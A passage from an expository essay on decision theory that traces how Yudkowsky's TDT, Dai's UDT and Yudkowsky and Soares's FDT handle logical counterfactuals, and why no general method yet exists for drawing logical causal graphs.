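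Suppose the Predictor tells you that you and Agent X make the same choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Agent X is a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. The Predictor read the paper, simulated you, saw you defect, and reported the match. If any inference from this report is allowed, you can conclude that the paper would cooperate if you did, and mutual cooperation looks better than mutual defection. Under the rule, your decision and the paper have separate arrows into the Predictor's comparison, so setting your decision to "cooperate" would change the result of the comparison but not the word on the paper. If you had instead read the code of two programs and proved, before either had run, that their outputs must match, the programs would share a node and you could cooperate.

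Some readers thought you should cooperate with Agent X anyway. They argued that the Predictor has ruled out the outcomes where the two choices differ, so only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are left to compare. A commenter in the thread answered this well by pointing out that if the Predictor told you that your answer would match some digit of π, you still wouldn't get to choose the digit.

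By the end of the exchange, Yudkowsky wanted to keep mathematical and physical uncertainty on separate levels. Mathematical inferences would run in both directions, because classical logic has no preferred direction ("if not A, then B" is equivalent to "if not B, then A"). Physical uncertainty would go on top, in an ordinary causal graph, and whatever the agent had learned by observing effects of its own decision would stay in that graph. He could hope that this was a special case of something more elegant, "but it would only be hope".

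Drescher replied that these proposals were circular. The rule applies to facts that depend on the decision, but dependence was what needed defining. The arrows can't define it, because the agent has to know what depends on what before drawing them. This seems right. The rule works for the box and the piece of paper because each story explains how the agent came to know what it knows. A reader can tell from that explanation which way the arrows go, but a program would have to work that out for itself.

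### Logical nodes without parents

A reader raised another objection in later forum debate. The reader recalled imagining, before Yudkowsky released any details, that TDT would connect computations to one another in a substantial graph and that the agent would cut one node in the middle off from its parents. The reader had been frustrated at not being able to work out how this would be done. In the theory Yudkowsky published, logical nodes have outgoing arrows but usually no incoming ones.

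When a node has no parents, surgery has no incoming arrows to cut, so setting the node gives the same result as conditioning on it, as in the formulas for Andy. Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma therefore show only that a physical causal graph needs some extra roots. They provide no evidence that logical facts form a causal graph of their own, with a right and a wrong direction for each arrow.

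Suppose Andy's computation takes one box if some theorem is true, and a machine on Neptune lights a lamp if the same theorem is true. The theorem would then be a parent of both Andy's decision and the lamp. When Andy supposes that he takes both boxes, cutting the arrow into his decision leaves his estimate for the lamp unchanged, while conditioning on the decision makes him expect the lamp to be off. The difference matters if the lamp stands for something he cares about. Only cutting agrees with Yudkowsky's treatment of A6, where the agent had to separate a supposed output from the reasons that would have produced it. So TDT does need logical nodes with parents. But nobody had drawn the graph for A6 or explained how a program would know which theorems were upstream of its choice and which were downstream.

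Participants in the same debate also discussed whether causation should have a special place in the theory. One suggested that causal graphs might just be an efficient way to compress probabilities, so that an agent able to reason about mathematics in general would get them without extra machinery. Another replied that a chain of arrows from a to b to c compresses exactly as well as the reversed chain, so compression can't be what makes one of them causal. An experiment can decide between the two chains if the nodes are physical events, but not if they are theorems, because no experiment can set a theorem to false.

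### Soares and Fallenstein's diagnosis

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI argue that the fault lies in how agents construct counterfactuals, since all these theories maximise expected utility in much the same way. CDT's counterfactuals go wrong when the world contains a copy of the agent, because they hold the copy's action fixed.

An agent could avoid the error by intervening on the node for its own algorithm, as Yudkowsky had proposed, if the graph included every logical connection. But Soares and Fallenstein didn't see how to encode those connections. Exact copies can share a node, but an opponent who matches the agent 90% of the time isn't running the same algorithm, so its node can't simply be merged with the agent's. Whoever draws the graph must therefore work out what depends on the agent's choice, which CDT does badly. Their paper treats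 the choice of whole policies and the theory of logical counterfactuals as separate advances on CDT. By then, UDT provided a reasonably clear formulation of policy choice, but there was still none for logical counterfactuals.

UDT also needed the missing theory. In a forum discussion of UDT's achievements, one of its proponents said that it seemed to handle every case of inconsistency over time for a single agent, but that games with several players remained open. For those games, UDT lacked an account of how different agents' computations are logically correlated.

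### What functional decision theory kept and changed

Yudkowsky and Soares introduced functional decision theory (FDT) two years after that diagnosis. They list TDT, along with work by Dai, Drescher and Spohn, among the earlier proposals that resemble FDT. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would yield the best outcome. It takes one box, cooperates with its twin and smokes in the smoking lesion problem, for the same reasons as a TDT agent.

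FDT keeps TDT's node for the agent's own decision and the surgery on that node, but the node stands for a function instead of a computation. A function is defined by which output goes with each input, regardless of how the output is computed. Gauss's shortcut and the long addition his teacher intended are different procedures that compute the same function. Functions therefore suit problems involving predictors, who rarely copy anyone's reasoning step by step.

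The paper also names the relation that the arrows represent. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish this from causal dependence and from statistical correlation. A lesion that causes both smoking and cancer is only correlated with the decision to smoke, because it contains no model of the smoker. A Predictor contains a model of the person it predicts, which they describe as a twin inside the Predictor's mind. They say an imperfect model weakens the dependence without eliminating it. But the definition covers systems that compute the same function, and a Predictor working from rough notes about somebody's character doesn't obviously do that. The new term describes the relation Drescher had asked about, but the paper doesn't provide a test for it.

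In the notation used for the older theories, with P for the agent's beliefs, G for its graph and o for its observation, the formula is:

FDT: EU(a) = Σ u(x) p(x | do(F(P, G, o) = a))

F is the decision function, so the agent considers what would follow if this function, given these inputs, returned a. TDT's formula has do(D = d) in the same place and then conditions on what the agent knows. In FDT's formula, the observation appears only as an input to F, where it identifies which output the agent is choosing. The agent doesn't condition on the observation, so FDT is updateless and its agent pays in counterfactual mugging.

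Dropping the observation also removes a fault that TDT would have in Drescher's problem even with the right graph. Suppose a TDT player sees the full box and holds the digit fixed, as Yudkowsky wanted. She first has to use the full box to update her beliefs about the digit, and the result depends on what she expects herself to do. If r is the probability she gives to taking one box, then:

p(digit is zero | box is full) = 0.1 × (1 − r) / (0.1 × (1 − r) + 0.9 × r)

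If she starts out undecided, with r at one half, the probability that the digit is zero comes to 10%. She concludes that taking both boxes would probably have left the large box empty, so she takes one. If she is sure that she will take both, the probability comes to 100%. She then calculates that one-boxing would have left the large box empty, so she takes both, as she expected. The switch happens when r is about 10%. An FDT player keeps the probability at 10% whatever she expects of herself, compares an expected $900,100 for one box with $101,000 for both, and takes one box.

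FDT also omits the ratifiability steps that Yudkowsky had wanted to add to TDT. He and Soares see it as an advantage that FDT agents need neither ratification procedures nor binding commitments.

The formula above chooses one act for one observation, as Dai's first algorithm did. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they prefer a version that chooses a whole policy, though the difference doesn't affect the problems in their paper. Arbital writes out a version of this kind:

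Q(s) = (argmax over π of Σ U(o) × P(⌜Q = π⌝ ▷ o))(s)

Here Q is the algorithm now running, s is its sense data, π is a policy, and o is an outcome. The corner brackets turn "Q's output is π" into a statement of logic. The triangle means "given, as a logical fact, that", so the agent adds up the utilities of the outcomes as they would be if Q's output were π. It picks the best policy and then looks up the action that policy gives for s.

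The difficult part is calculating the triangle. Arbital says that nobody has an exact algorithm for it, and offers two partial substitutes. One is to add "Q's output is π" as a premise and see what a theorem prover can derive, which works in some games between programs but allows spurious proofs. The other is the older theory, TDT, which can be used to calculate the triangle when somebody has supplied a causal graph with logical nodes. Arbital also says that there is no general algorithm for building such graphs, and that it isn't clear whether TDT can represent anything more complicated than "run this exact algorithm in two different places".

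The 2017 formula has the same gap. The graph, G, is one of the inputs to the decision function, and FDT specifies how to use it but not how to obtain it.

Arbital relies on Yudkowsky's defence of TDT, that writers on CDT also take their counterfactual probabilities as given. This defence doesn't help an agent that has to build its own graph. A causal agent that is unsure about an arrow can run an experiment or look up somebody else's, but no experiment will help an FDT agent that is unsure whether its decision has an arrow to a digit of π.

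### Attempts to construct the graph since 2017

Work up to 2026 has not supplied a general rule for drawing the graph. Logical induction provides probabilities but no arrows, and Garrabrant's factored sets do not use graphs. Mechanised causal graphs, and the causal models that some philosophers use for impossible suppositions, still require the person drawing them to choose the logical arrows.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* relies on learning from experience, which looks more promising for part of the problem. Experience can show how often two computations agree, but it alone can't distinguish the twin from the piece of paper, because a player who has always defected will have matched the paper every time.

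The other response is that the graph is unnecessary. Dai took this view from the start, since his agent adds a statement about its own output to what it knows and recomputes its probabilities. The view is more plausible for an agent that doesn't update on its observations than it was when Drescher wrote. Before the letter arrives, being someone who pays is no evidence about termites, and before the player sees the box, her policy is no evidence about a digit of π. An updateless agent that merely conditions on its policy therefore needs no graph to refuse to pay when the letter arrives or to take one box from Drescher's Predictor.

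This leaves cases where the policy itself is evidence of something it doesn't control, such as a lesion that affects how people decide. If those problems are badly defined, as some philosophers suspect, the direction of the logical arrows may matter much less than Yudkowsky thought in 2010. The strength of the connections still matters, because even without arrows and surgery, Kang's supporter has to estimate how many other people will stay at home if she does.
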